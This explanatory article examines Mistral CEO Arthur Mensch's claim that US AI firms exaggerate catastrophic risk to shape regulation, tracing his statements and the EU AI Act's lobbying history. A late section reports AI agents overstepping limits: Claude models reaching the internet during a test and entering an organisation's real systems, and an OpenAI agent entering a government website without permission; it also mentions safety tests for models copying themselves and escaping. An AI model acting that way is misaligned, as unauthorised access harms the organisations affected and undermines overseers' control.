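# Arthur Mensch's claim that US AI companies use warnings of catastrophe to capture regulation

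## Who is Arthur Mensch, and what does he accuse American AI companies of?

Arthur Mensch, born in 1992, is a French AI researcher and the chief executive of Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for almost three years before founding Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. Since then he has repeatedly accused the large American AI companies of warning of catastrophe to get governments to adopt rules that protect them and hold back rivals that release open models.

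The most severe warnings concern existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. People in this debate also speak of "extreme" or "catastrophic" risk, which includes lesser disasters with mass casualties, such as an engineered epidemic.

### Mistral's business

Mistral gives some of its models away and charges for others. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) reported that customers were paying for premium proprietary models, a platform on which technical teams build and customise their own systems, and subscriptions to its chatbot. Mistral has since added data centres. It tells companies and governments that they can run AI on machines they control, without depending on a foreign supplier.

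Mistral has grown quickly. It raised its first €105 million in June 2023, weeks after its founding, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm that advises it. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about €21 billion ($24 billion). A year earlier it was valued at €11.7 billion, according to the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts in *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Mistral now has over 1,000 employees and more than 125 business customers, and its finance chief expects $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. It is very large for a European start-up but much smaller than the companies Mensch criticises. Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic at $965 billion, about forty times Mistral's value, and OpenAI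 at $852 billion.

Mistral's funding is less European than its image, so the quarrel is not simply between France and America. Samsung led the September round. Mistral's press release, reprinted by StorageNewsletter as *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), also lists the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the American chipmaker Nvidia as investors. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe.

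Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, though. According to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he told the French Senate in May 2024 that Mistral was the alternative to big American companies that keep their models behind closed services. Without such an alternative, he said, four companies would hold the keys to the technology. Two years later he was urging businesses to abandon closed models altogether, and Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, pointed out that this argument also advertised Mistral's own products. Rules that go easy on open models are also worth money to Mistral, so Mensch would have a reason to argue for them whether or not his account of his competitors' motives is right.

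### Open-weight and closed models

Training a language model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own servers, and users can only send prompts and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it.

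OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on closed models, while Mistral offers both open-weight and closed ones. It published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, but has kept a number of others closed. When it began selling closed models through Microsoft's cloud in 2024, some observers accused it of abandoning its principles. Like most open-weight developers, Mistral does not publish its training data, so purists refuse to call such models "open source", though Mensch and many others use the term.

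The main issue for regulation is who controls a model after its release. A company with a closed model can watch how people use it, block an account, or change the model for everybody at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI's monitoring could detect someone using ChatGPT to mass-produce false tweets about an election (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which users copy a file from one another. The model had no built-in moderation. Mistral has no list of the people who hold copies and cannot alter or retrieve those copies.

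If a law made developers liable for what other people later do with their models, a closed developer could respond by spending more on monitoring. An open-weight developer can't monitor use that way, so it would have to test the model harder before release and anticipate what strangers might turn it into by further training, including versions with the safety training removed. If the remaining liability were still too large, its only option would be not to publish. It would find a recall order even harder to comply with. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, proposed an agency with authority to recall products after release. OpenAI could obey such an order within the hour, but Mistral could only take down its own download page, and the copies already downloaded would keep working.

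These points don't show that such rules are wrong. If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is public, that is also a reason to examine the decision to publish it more carefully. How carefully depends on how dangerous the models are, which Mensch disputes.

### What the American companies said in May 2023

Altman's proposal to the Senate went well beyond monitoring. Asked by Senator John Kennedy what rules he would make, he said he would set up an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results. He told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

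Altman also said repeatedly that small developers should face a lighter version of this. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw its line, Altman answered that the easiest way would be a threshold of computing power used in training. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, later adopted a threshold of that kind. Altman said he would prefer a line based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted open-source projects, researchers and start-ups below the line to work under a different framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that a company like his could carry and a smaller one could not. But he said small models could still cause great harm, and their makers would still have rules to follow.

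Marcus spoke next, agreed with all of it, and added a warning about regulatory capture, in which the rules achieve little except to "keep out the little players". So within weeks of Mistral's founding, a witness who wanted strict regulation had told the Senate of the suspicion that Mensch is now known for.

Another of Altman's answers is harder to reconcile with his concern for small firms. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a handful of companies to control the technology, Altman saw both danger and benefit. He said that having fewer companies at the leading edge would leave fewer to monitor carefully, although consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. A regulator might well agree, but the view is also convenient for the head of a leading company.

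The statement that people most often have in mind when they talk about the industry's warnings appeared two weeks later, on 30 May. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and a long list of professors.

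The signatories asked for no licence, threshold or agency, so the statement by itself would not have cost competitors any money. The accusation has force only when one combines the warning with a proposal such as Altman's. The American companies also disagreed with each other. Meta's leaders did not sign. At the Senate hearing, IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which is close to what Mensch has argued in Europe.

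### Regulatory capture and rivals' costs

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to serve the public come to serve the companies they regulate. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and firms acquire, partly because it can keep new competitors out of a market. His best-known claim is that, in general, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

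"As a rule" is too strong. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and the economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules can do real good for health or safety and still favour some firms over others. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, which big established firms can afford more easily than small inventive ones, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that unsafe drugs aren't a real danger. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and their costs drove many small banks out of the market.

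Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, added the part of the theory that best fits Mensch's accusation. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* started from the observation that businesses often want the protection regulation can provide. The title comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, liked the ban because it shut their legal competitors for a day, but their profits alone might never have persuaded a legislature. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was evil, and they supplied the public reason for a law that profited the bootleggers.

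In Mensch's version, the AI companies are the bootleggers, and the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists. The comparison needs care, because Yandle's Baptists meant what they said, and the story leaves open whether Sunday drinking did any harm. One person can also be both. An executive may believe that AI could kill everyone and also notice that a licensing system would suit the company.

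A company can gain from backing rules that bind it too if they cost its competitors proportionally more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every firm €1 million a year, whatever its size. For a firm with revenue of €10 million, that is 10% of revenue, quite possibly its whole profit. For a firm with revenue of €10 billion, it is 0.01%. If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large one, the large firm comes out ahead if its profit margin on those sales is above 10%. If fifty such small firms close and their customers also move, a margin above 0.2% is enough.

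If the small firm in this example were exempt, as Altman suggested, its cost would drop to zero while the large firm still paid. But Mistral is no longer that small. On $1 billion of revenue (about €860 million), the same rule would cost it roughly 0.12%, which is twelve times the large firm's share but still not much. The rule is more awkward for a company that crosses the threshold because it wants to train models as powerful as the leaders', but has only a fraction of their income to pay for compliance. Mistral may well be in that position, and an exemption for small developers would not help it.

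### Four claims in one accusation

Mensch's accusation contains four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. The extreme risks are not real, or not near.
2. The companies voice them for gain.
3. The rules they seek would favour large firms.
4. Open-weight developers would be hurt most.

The first is a question about technology, which facts about lobbying can't answer. If AI could help someone start an epidemic, it could do so whether or not OpenAI profits from mentioning it. The second is about motive, and knowing whether the risks are real wouldn't settle it. People can exploit a true warning as well as a false one, and the executives may sincerely believe in the risks even if they are imaginary.

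The third and fourth are about the effects of particular rules, so whether they are true depends on the rule. Drug approval shows that the third can be true of a worthwhile measure that nobody proposed in bad faith. The fourth is easy to confuse with the third because Mistral is both smaller than its American rivals and more open. But a rule that made developers liable for every later use of their models would be a serious problem for a large company such as Meta when it publishes weights, and much less of one for a start-up with a closed model. A flat licence fee would be a bigger problem for the start-up than for Meta.

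## What exactly did he say, where and when?

The earliest explicit version of Mensch's accusation with a firm date appeared in the New York Times in April 2024. People often date the accusation to interviews he gave in France in 2023 and 2024, but this is unconfirmed. His best documented statements in French are from 2026, and the accusation had changed a good deal by then.

### Before the accusation

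In November 2023 the EU was considering rules in its AI Act for "foundation models", as large models that can do many different tasks were then called. Mensch published a text opposing the idea, and Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced a passage from it on 16 November. Mensch compared language models to C, a general-purpose programming language. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote. Governments ban the malware instead. He thought the law should likewise regulate what people do with language models rather than the models themselves, since "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

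In that passage he doesn't allege lobbying, name a company or discuss why anyone wants the rules. The part of the accusation he comes closest to making is that the extreme risks are not real or not near, but he says only that the models of 2023 did nothing that called for a new kind of law. His comparison with C also overlooks that a language model can give an attacker some of the knowledge needed to write malware, which a programming language can't.

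Mensch next appeared in a friendly setting, a podcast from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is an investor in Mistral. In the episode, *Safety in Numbers*, released on 11 December, Midha and Mensch (2023) discussed misconceptions about open source and how open models compared with closed ones. Midha was a partner at the firm. The episode's published description contains no accusations.

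Mensch was more outspoken in early 2024, in a conversation with the investor Elad Gil at the software company Figma. He said that Mistral "had to speak up" because in October there had been "a big movement against open source AI", according to Gil's published transcript, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. He complained that people were merging separate discussions. One was about existential risk, which he called "ill defined" and short of scientific evidence. Another was about language models helping to make biological weapons, for which he also saw no evidence. He wanted people to focus on controlling models' output, handling their biases and evaluating products properly.

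By then he was openly disputing the extreme risks, and he saw open-source developers as the people under attack. But he didn't say who was behind the movement or what they stood to gain.

### "A fear-mongering lobby"

Mensch made this claim in the New York Times interview, at Mistral's offices in Paris. DT Next reprinted the article as *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, and Hogg (2024) quoted from the interview in Fortune on 12 April, in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic's case against open models is that people could use them to spread disinformation or even create destructive weapons. Mensch dismissed these concerns as the narrative of "a fear-mongering lobby" that included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He said these companies wanted to cement their dominance by persuading policymakers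 to enact rules that would squash their rivals.

This accuses the companies of attempting regulatory capture by voicing fears for gain and seeking rules that would favour large firms. The context implies that open-weight developers would suffer most, because the argument was about whether open models are too dangerous to publish. But only the words "a fear-mongering lobby" are a direct quotation. The list of companies and their motive are the journalist's paraphrase.

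Mensch named Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the big American cloud providers, which is a little odd because the article had just attributed the warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice wasn't arbitrary, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. But Microsoft had also taken a small stake in Mistral that February, so Mensch was accusing one of his own shareholders. He told Gil that selling Mistral's largest model through Microsoft's cloud had brought in about 1,000 customers almost immediately. If anything, the accusation counts in favour of his sincerity, because a public quarrel with Microsoft was not obviously good for business.

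In the same interview he described Silicon Valley's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people's general abilities, as "very religious". Hogg quotes him as adding, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." This is a weak argument, because how fervently people believe in a technology is poor evidence of whether it will work.

Mensch did expect AI to become powerful. He predicted a revolution in the workplace "not in 10 years but more like in two", and two years later he told French deputies that Mistral's engineers no longer wrote lines of code themselves. He is sceptical about catastrophe but optimistic about what models can do. This makes his position harder to defend than that of someone who thinks the technology is overrated, because he has to explain why very capable systems won't be very dangerous. Hogg suggested that Mensch's wish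 for light regulation might explain why he dismissed the more worrying possibilities.

Mensch spoke to the economic affairs committee of the French Sénat on 22 May 2024. French Tech Journal reported that he warned there about four companies holding the keys. This is a complaint about market concentration, and it could be true even if no one had exaggerated a danger.

### Diversion, marketing and monopolies

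Mensch was much blunter on 20 February 2026, when he spoke to the newspaper Le Monde and the radio station France Inter at an international AI summit in New Delhi. Altman had suggested at the summit that AI needed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he thought "true superintelligence" could be only a couple of years away. In January, Amodei had published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", about the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to create biological weapons.

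"These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch replied, in the English version of Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the extreme risks were "still science fiction" and called the speeches about them "very deliberately crafted" diversions. He said the real near-term danger was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the tools for exerting it were "in the hands of the very people who are talking about extreme risks".

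He had never put the first two claims more strongly: the risks aren't real yet, and the companies talk about them on purpose. But here he didn't accuse the companies of regulatory capture. In 2024 he had said they wanted rules, whereas now he said they wanted to distract people, which would suit a company hoping to avoid rules about its chatbot's political influence. A company could want both licensing for dangerous models and no interference with its chatbot, but evidence for one motive would not be evidence for the other. Mensch also didn't discuss whom an international agency would favour, although Altman had just proposed one.

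On 12 May he testified under oath to a National Assembly commission of inquiry into France's digital dependence. Philippe Latombe, who chairs the commission, asked him whether Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws in software, was as powerful as people said. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), he answered that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing. He didn't name the competitor, but the question was about Mythos, and he mentioned the model himself a few sentences later.

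He explained the phrase by saying that everybody's models had been getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for six months, at a steady and predictable rate. He said another American company and some Chinese ones had models that did exactly the same thing as Mythos, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities people had credited Mythos with finding. He gave the deputies no test results to support this.

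Mensch was accusing Anthropic of misleading advertising, by exaggerating how special its model was. But he was also confirming the danger. A capability that several companies share, one of which publishes many of its models for anyone to download, is more worrying than one that a single company keeps on its own servers. Mensch concluded instead that France needed to control the technology itself, because it could not let Mythos scan the French army's code. Later in the hearing he said that regulation in technology favours big companies, but he didn't connect this with the fear marketing.

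The two ideas appeared together in June. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), published on the 10th, again quotes Mensch on "marketing de la peur" and adds the phrase in its title, which means "to cement monopolies". According to its summary, OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation, and Mensch thinks they want it simply to stop competitors from catching up. The accusation is the same as in 2024, but the companies named are different. Both phrases are Mensch's, while the company names come from franceinfo's summary and not from the words it quotes.

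### September and October 2026

The argument intensified in September. *« Dario a raison »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that on the 12th Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Two days later, Mensch replied on X, telling companies to keep designing and building their own AI models and systems and promising that there would then be no apocalypse for them. His reply was partly a joke and partly an advertisement, since Mistral's business is helping companies build their own AI.

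Mistral followed it with a more careful statement on 15 September, the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. The company said that certain players were using the moment "pour renforcer leur position de marché" (to strengthen their market position), as quoted in Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). According to a fuller version in Portuguese, AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), Mistral said they were doing this by promoting regulations designed to favour themselves over their competitors. The statement names no company and came from Mistral rather than from Mensch personally, though it agrees closely with what he had said in June.

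In the same statement, Mistral accepted much of what the Americans were saying. It agreed that AI models become powerful actors when people give them tools and some freedom to act. It said the risk was more than technical, because careless deployment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had already caused serious harm in recent months. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, reported for Reuters on 18 September that Mistral and others were accusing their US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. A Chinese summary of their report, IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同* (2026), adds that Mistral said the risks had been clear for months. Mistral was now questioning the timing of the warnings and the proposed remedy more than whether there was a danger.

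Mensch went further on 29 September, when he told the American broadcaster CNBC that the US debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the events around the interview. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into the real systems of an organisation. In September, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. These incidents give some support to the charge of negligence, but they don't show that the debate was a cover for it. Anthropic had described the July cases itself, and the day before the interview OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model because it fell short of the company's safety standards, which would be an expensive step if the concern for safety were only a cover.

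Mensch gave one more interview, on France Inter on 8 October. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that he played down the apocalyptic risks and said Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders. So although he had acknowledged trouble with agents in September, he still did not accept existential risk.

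### How the accusation changed

The table matches Mensch's main statements to the four claims: that the risks are unreal or distant (1), that US AI companies warn of them for gain (2), that the rules favour large firms (3) and that open-weight developers are harmed (4).

| Date and venue | Wording | Aimed at | Claims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, public text | "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" | The draft AI Act | 1, weakly | Willison |
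| Early 2024, talk at Figma | "ill defined" (of existential risk) | A movement against open source | 1; 4 by implication | Gil |
| April 2024, New York Times | "a fear-mongering lobby" | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 2, 3; 1 and 4 by implication | DT Next |
| 20 February 2026, Le Monde and France Inter | "distraction tactics" | Altman, Amodei | 1, 2 | Le Monde |
| 12 May 2026, National Assembly | "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) | An unnamed American competitor | 2 | Assemblée nationale |
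| 10 June 2026, franceinfo | "solidifier des monopoles" (to cement monopolies) | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2, 3 | franceinfo |
| 15 September 2026, Mistral's statement to AFP | "renforcer leur position de marché" (to strengthen their market position) | Unnamed companies | 2, 3 | Boursorama |
| 29 September 2026, CNBC | "a cover for the negligence" | Unnamed competitors | 2, with concealment as the gain | Constantin |

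Mensch's targets shifted from the cloud giants to OpenAI and Anthropic. The motive he alleged also changed, from blocking rivals in 2024 to diverting attention from political influence in February 2026 and hiding negligence in late September. But the accusation about blocking rivals came back in June and in Mistral's statement of 15 September.

Mensch accuses the companies of seeking regulatory capture only in his statements of April 2024, June 2026 and 15 September 2026. In the others, he accuses them of distracting the public, advertising dishonestly or covering up carelessness, any of which a company could do without ever having asked for regulation.

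The charge of negligence is in tension with the charge of capture. If Mistral's competitors deploy dangerous agents carelessly, governments have an ordinary reason to regulate them, and the competitors' warnings about their own technology are at least partly correct. Mensch can hold both views, provided he thinks the rules those competitors propose wouldn't have prevented the carelessness. He would then need to say which rules would. In its September statement, Mistral recommended suitable computing infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights, all measures for customers to set up or buy.

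In early 2024, Mensch said he was speaking out because of the attack on open source. In the 2026 quotations, he talks about competitors, monopolies and market position, and none of them contains the fourth claim, that open-weight developers would be hurt most.

### The risks he accepts

Mensch has warned about several dangers himself, and he seems to have changed his mind about one of them. In early 2024 he told Gil that deepfakes and imitated voices were "very concerning" but that generating text was "never an enabler of very harmful behavior". He explained that misinformation is limited by how far people can spread it, not by how much they can write. By February 2026 he considered influence over opinions and votes the real near-term risk of AI. Le Monde adds that he had already warned of an "information oligopoly" and described assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as potential "thought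 control instruments".

The two positions are compatible if a large part of the electorate uses one company's chatbot, because that company then controls both the writing and the spreading. Mistral has little of this power. Mensch told the National Assembly that its consumer business was not significant.

Mensch also raised a cultural concern, telling the New York Times that American models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. He made the same point to the deputies in May 2026, saying that without European models, Europe would depend on choices that Americans and Chinese had made about language and ethics.

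Concentration of power is his oldest concern. He testified that he and his co-founders saw an oligopoly forming while they worked for the big American companies and created Mistral to counter it. He has since extended the argument to electricity, saying that American companies can afford to buy up France's surplus power for their data centres before European demand arrives, and that in two years it would be too late to respond.

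He also takes seriously the risk that agents will misbehave in ways well short of catastrophe. In May he told the deputies that models posed a real security issue once they could take irreversible actions, such as running code or operating a supply chain, and that Mistral had a team devoted to it. In September he told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), a longer extract from the CNBC report, gives his solution as the monitoring systems that Mistral provides to its customers. An agent that enters a system without permission is far less serious than one that ends human control of the future, but it is a small example of the kind of failure that people who fear the larger one have in mind. Mensch has not explained in these statements why the problem should stay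 small as agents improve.

His list largely omits military AI. He told the deputies that Europe needed AI in autonomous systems to deter Russia, and that a company has no legitimacy to tell an army how to use its products.

Most of these warnings also suit Mistral commercially, since it sells a European alternative and monitoring for agents. Mensch's warnings about work are harder to explain by commercial interest, because Mistral sells the automation. He told the Assemblée nationale that some occupations were almost disappearing, that unemployment might rise in some fields, and that value was moving from labour to capital, most of it outside Europe. He said these changes, together with competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit, made the situation "assez explosive" (fairly explosive).

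## Does the history of the EU AI Act support him?

The history of the Act mostly does not support him. While EU lawmakers were writing it, the American companies Mensch accuses were lobbying for lighter rules on their own models, and Mistral was lobbying for much the same thing. His argument about the cost of compliance is stronger, because that cost does burden small firms more, although the Act's heaviest duties apply to almost none of them.

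### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A model that can do many things is hard to regulate this way because its developer can't know what every customer will do with it. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member governments in late 2021, wanted to exempt the developer and regulate whoever put the model to a risky use.

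France dropped the Slovenian wording after it took over the Council presidency, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. The French draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), covered any general-purpose system, open source or not, that customers might put to a high-risk use. Developers would have had duties on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security, but small and medium-sized firms were exempt. A larger developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

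The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only through a later act that specified how.

The European Parliament wanted more regulation. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators proposed automatically treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament had dropped that idea by 14 June, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). Instead it created a separate category for foundation models. Their developers would have had to, among other things, account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by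 byte*, 2023). Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

In October, negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission discussed adding a stricter tier for "very capable" models, with independent audits. They seemed close to a deal on 24 October, but the talks broke down on 10 November after larger member states turned against the idea, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

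The three governments didn't get everything they wanted. The agreement of 9 December 2023 put binding duties on all general-purpose models and extra ones on the most powerful, but it dropped most of what Parliament had asked for. The Council gave its final approval in May 2024.

### Cédric O's account

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. On 13 May 2026, the day after Mensch's hearing, he testified under oath to the same parliamentary commission and gave a different account of the Act's history. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said the European Commission "woke up" after Elon Musk's letter and decided it urgently had to regulate large models. For the first time, he said, Europe was regulating the technology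 itself instead of its uses.

He meant the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. Musk and the other signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If O is right, a warning of catastrophe led to rules that Mistral disliked. But the letter would be a strange example of a leading company protecting itself, because the pause would have delayed OpenAI's next model while everyone else caught up with GPT-4, and Musk was setting up a competitor to OpenAI at the time.

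The dates don't fit O's account very well either. Both the French draft and the Council's common position came before the letter. The draft came ten months earlier, in the month O left the government. The letter may have made lawmakers more anxious to act, but they were already working on general-purpose models. O has a point about the change of approach, though. The Council's texts tied the duties to possible high-risk uses, whereas the final Act regulates the models themselves, and the tier for the most powerful models emerged only in autumn 2023.

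O also testified that the provisions he had publicly objected to entered the text in September 2023. But at the end of June he had helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies complained that the law would regulate foundation models heavily and burden their developers with disproportionate costs and liability. So he was campaigning against Parliament's version more than two months before the date he gave.

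O said that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit) when he moved from government to Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) contrasts his campaign with a remark he made as a minister at a conference in New York: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." The remark is too general to prove that he reversed his position. O told the deputies that he still favours tougher rules for some risky uses, including AI products for children, which his present company makes. The French draft is harder to reconcile with his claim, because it covered open-source models before anyone had put them to a particular use. He could reply that it exempted small firms, so Mistral in 2023, with 22 employees, would have had no obligations under those provisions.

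### What the American companies asked for

OpenAI's lobbying took place mostly in 2022, before its chief executive became known for asking governments for regulation. Perrigo (2023) reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents that TIME obtained from the Commission under freedom-of-information rules. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told officials they worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The company objected in particular to an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might take for human work. Parliament's final position didn't contain that amendment.

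OpenAI answered that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its spokesperson also told Perrigo that the company backed the new category of foundation models. So OpenAI was willing to accept some rules, but lighter ones than those it had managed to avoid. In May 2023, the same month he proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon took this back.

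Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Mensch made nearly the same argument eight months later. Microsoft also wanted Parliament's references to independent experts removed. Google wrote in September that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only when they were used for high-risk purposes. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

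The companies disagreed about the stricter tier. Google wanted negotiators to reject it. Microsoft, in a paper of 13 October, wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models. The Future Society, a policy group, estimated that about ten providers would have fallen into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft was supporting a rule that would burden itself and its partner OpenAI while exempting most of their smaller competitors, which is close to the opposite of raising rivals' costs. It may have judged that a narrow rule was the best it could get.

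Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that wants stricter rules, and its documents and meeting counts are more useful than its verdicts. It concluded that the companies had captured the process, meaning that they had weakened the law, whereas Mensch accuses them of wanting a law that hurts others. The group did write in 2023 that talk of existential risk had helped the companies get access to politicians and distracted attention from harms AI was already causing. That supports Mensch's complaint in February 2026 about "distraction tactics", though the group offered no internal document showing that the companies intended to distract.

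### Mistral's campaign and the Microsoft deal

Mistral had remarkable access for a company of its size. Just over two months after it was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. It opened a lobbying office that summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote on Twitter that, for the first time in his life, the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

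In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Like Mistral, it wanted the law to regulate applications, not models. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the American executives' visits had made policymakers more receptive, and that these two small companies then had the decisive influence through the French and German governments.

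O's role drew particular criticism. According to the same group, France's ethics authority barred him after he left office from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. It mentions complaints from French senators, but no ruling that he broke these restrictions.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment. Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied to soften the Act, as MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported. The deal drew criticism in Brussels because Mistral had argued that Europe needed independent champions. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that, according to many people involved in the Act, Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end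 of the negotiations because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The Commission also said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

The overlap shows that Mistral had an interest it hadn't disclosed, but not that Microsoft was directing the campaign. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. By October, Microsoft was asking for rules on the most capable models, while Mistral and the French government opposed any binding rules on models.

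O told the deputies in 2026 that Mistral had merely expressed its scepticism about regulating the technology itself. In early 2024 Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". If the big American companies had been trying to crush Mistral with European rules, they had failed, and Mistral had got much of what it wanted with a few dozen people.

### What the final rules require

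Every developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under the Act. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

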